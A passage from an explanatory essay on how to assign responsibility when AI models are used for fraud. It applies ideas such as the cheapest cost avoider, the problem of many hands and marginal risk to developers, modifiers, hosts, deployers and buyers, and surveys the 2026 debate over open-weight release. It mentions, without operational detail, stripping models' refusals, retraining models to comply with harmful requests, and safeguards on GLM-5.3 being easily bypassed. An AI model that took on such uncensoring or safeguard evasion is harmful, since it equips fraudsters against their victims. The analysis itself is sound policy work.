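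Developers can reply that foreseeing crime in general is not enough to make them responsible, or every maker of phones and kitchen knives would share the blame. Responsibility depends more on whether the developer could have identified a particular offender and stopped them. Once Trend Micro had told Google about Xanthorox, for example, Google would have shared the blame with the buyers if it had kept serving it. For an open-weight model, responsibility depends mainly on what the developer did before release.

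How much work the criminal had to do also matters. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that criminals can cause only by skillfully adapting a model from harm that a public model enables "out of the box". The argument from free choice is weaker in the second case, because the developer supplied a product ready for misuse.

This argument does little to protect deployers who want their buyers to commit crimes. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) cites an 1861 English law under which someone who helps with a serious offence can be "punished as a principal offender". Kaiserman wants to abandon accomplice liability, but a deployer could still be to blame for their own decision to supply a criminal tool.

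### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi largely set blame aside and argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever doing so costs less than paying. The argument suits crimes by anonymous sellers, who have little reason to fear liability because nobody can identify them.

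When someone resells access to a hosted model, the cheapest cost avoider is usually the developer, which can search the requests it receives and close the seller's account. Suppose the buyers of one wrapper defraud companies of $500,000 a year. The developer could spend $50,000 finding and closing the wrapper's accounts, which would prevent half the losses. The other half would continue because some buyers would move elsewhere. The developer would therefore spend 20 cents for each dollar of loss prevented.

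Alternatively, 10,000 companies could each spend $200 on training staff to confirm new bank details by phone. If this prevented $400,000 of the losses, it would cost $5 for each dollar of loss prevented. But the training would also prevent frauds unrelated to the wrapper, and it would be the cheaper measure if it prevented more than $10 million in fraud in total.

Who should bear responsibility for a stolen key depends on how the thief got it. A customer who published the key by mistake could have prevented the theft most easily. But the cloud company can make a spending cap the default for everyone and watch for sudden jumps in use. It is also better placed to protect customers who have never turned on its AI services, since they have no reason to think about limits on services they don't use.

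Who should bear responsibility is least clear for uncensored models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that people who modify a model's weights directly may be better able to reduce the resulting risks than those who modify it through an API. But someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals is unlikely to restore them. The model's host may therefore be the cheapest cost avoider that the law can reach.

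A host such as Hugging Face could find uncensored models fairly easily, since the program in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified thousands from their descriptions and origins. Deciding which to remove would be much harder, because most have lawful uses. A duty to review models that people promote for crime would therefore be easier to justify than a duty to remove every uncensored model.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also describe hosting platforms and deployers as the main points of control that remain after a model is released. They work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so stands to benefit if others take on these duties.

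One objection to Calabresi's approach is that the party who can prevent a harm cheaply may have done nothing wrong. A business with a stolen API key, for example, is also a victim. Calabresi's supporters can reply that making the business pay does not mean condemning it, and that the business can still try to recover the money from the criminal.

Another objection is that developers could avoid responsibility by giving up control. A rule that required developers to monitor hosted models but imposed no obligations once they published the files would encourage publication. Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have prevented the harm before release as well as after it, and before release that is nearly always the developer.

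### When many people contribute

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. A similar argument could excuse almost everyone behind a malicious chatbot. The developer made a general tool, the modifier spent an afternoon changing it, the host stored one file among hundreds of thousands, and the deployer never contacted the victim. If responsibility requires a large contribution, perhaps only the buyer is responsible.

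Thompson rejected the common solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group. Neither fits this trade well, because the modifier does not take orders from the developer and the participants may never have met. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

Judging people separately also avoids the mistake of treating blame as a fixed total, so that blaming one person more means blaming the others less. Suppose one man robs a shop alone, and three equally willing men rob another shop together. Each of the three is more than a third as guilty as the man who acted alone. Blame depends on what a person did, what they knew and how they were connected to the harm. Blaming a careless developer therefore does not excuse the buyer or reduce the blame of a deployer who knowingly supplies fraudsters.

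Unlike blame, compensation has a fixed total. A company that loses $60,000 should get $60,000 back, however many people were at fault. If nobody could find the others at fault, a court might make a slightly careless developer pay all of it. Some people may therefore accept that developers share the blame but still oppose making them pay in full.

Even if blame has no fixed total, Thompson's criteria keep it from spreading to everyone. Under them, the company that supplied the server's electricity is not to blame, because it did not knowingly help with a fraud and could not reasonably have discovered it. The criteria are less helpful when several people each had a small part of the information and nobody had a clear duty to check.

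Legislators could assign such duties in advance, but there is no agreement on who should have them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues also leave this question open.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

A developer can also argue that its model made no difference because criminals already had other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models add to that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

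They propose estimating it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had omitted or only partly completed some of these steps. In their own analysis, the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The first conclusion is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

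The test is meant to assess the risks of a release, not to decide who is to blame. Anyone who uses it as a defence must also assume that developers are responsible only for the difference their own model makes. On that assumption, a developer would bear almost no responsibility for a fraudster's email if the fraudster could have written it with another free model.

The AI company Thinking Machines used marginal risk when deciding to release two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and found them still comparable to existing open-weight models on tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The company did not think comparing abilities was enough, so it also considered whether features such as easy customisation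 could make the models simpler to misuse.

If every developer can excuse itself because criminals could use another company's model, none may ever be responsible. Suppose two companies publish equally capable models in the same week. Each can correctly say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, although criminals would have a weaker tool if neither had published. The argument also gives companies a reason to wait, since a company that publishes a week after its rival can say that the rival created the risk.

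Small increases can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each new release raised losses from fraud by 3 percent, every developer could call its own contribution negligible, but losses would double after 24 releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases warrants a stricter standard.

A group of new models could add substantial risk even if none of them did so alone. One solution is to compare them all with the same baseline, such as the tools available a year earlier, and consider their effects together. This would require competitors to cooperate or a regulator to set the baseline.

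Marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing alternatives already allow, is useful for deciding which models to restrict, since banning one of many similar models would achieve little. But it is a poor excuse for someone who intends to help criminals. A deployer who sells to fraudsters is responsible even if the fraudsters could have gone to a competitor, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if another driver was available.

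### The dispute over open release

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open-weight models make AI cheaper for start-ups and universities, increase competition, and give customers control over their own data. They acknowledged that developers cannot control the weights after release, but opposed a ban. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had joined, although most of their models are closed.

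There is also a strong case for open release in research and in sectors that handle confidential information. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after its developer retires it. OpenAI's retirement of the Davinci models disabled WolfGPT and would also have ended any research that used them. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model without sending patients' or customers' data to its developer.

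The best example of open models helping defenders is an attack on Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that closed AI tools blocked the investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This shows that refusals can hinder defenders in an emergency, but not that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall.

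Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never called for a ban. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, with less capable ones exempt. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. In biology, for example, he fears that an attacker could make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

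Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away. NVIDIA, which signed the letter, sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models.

Amodei had gone further in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". Open-weight models can only be blocked, because their release cannot be reversed.

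Many supporters of open release already accept some testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI said when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 that versions retrained for harmful use had not reached its threshold for high capability. Thinking Machines favours widening access in stages, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues would require the most testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models, and much less for those well behind.

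The remaining disagreement is largely about whether testing should be compulsory and how much evidence should justify a restriction. The open letter asks for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions, while Amodei wants tests to reveal the danger before anyone gets hurt. His position is more convincing for the most capable models, because by the time criminals have demonstrated the harm, nobody can recall the files. It is much less convincing for weaker models that add little to what criminals can already do.

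A model can still be harmful after passing a test or being released gradually. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release because Z.ai gave security partners access before publishing the weights, but Anthropic's researchers found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

### One fraud and four people

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests and publishes it after tests find it no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. A modifier removes the refusals and uploads the result for people who write crime fiction. A deployer runs this version on a rented server and advertises it to fraudsters for $40 a month. A buyer uses it to impersonate a supplier, and a company pays $60,000 into the wrong account.

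| | Intervening choice | Cheapest cost avoider | Many hands | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably not responsible | Could do little after release | Contributed, but not willingly to a fraud | Added almost nothing |
| Modifier | Probably not responsible | Could have kept the file private, but may be hard to find | Removed the refusals deliberately, but for fiction | Added little if similar models were available |
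| Deployer | Responsible for helping | Could stop at once, but is anonymous | Contributed knowingly and willingly | May have added little, but this is no excuse |
| Buyer | Responsible | Could simply not commit the fraud, but is hard to find | Contributed knowingly and willingly | Other tools are no excuse |

The deployer and the buyer are clearly to blame. The case against the developer is weak, and a test before release probably wouldn't have prevented the fraud, since even old models can write a convincing email. The modifier is harder to judge. If the modifier had recommended the model for invoice fraud, serving fiction writers would no longer be much of an excuse.

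If the deployer had instead rented access to a hosted model, the developer could have closed the account, and would share the blame if it had ignored a credible warning. The developer would also bear more responsibility if it had published an open-weight model without testing its ability to find software flaws that no earlier open-weight model could find, and the buyer had used one of those flaws to break into the company.
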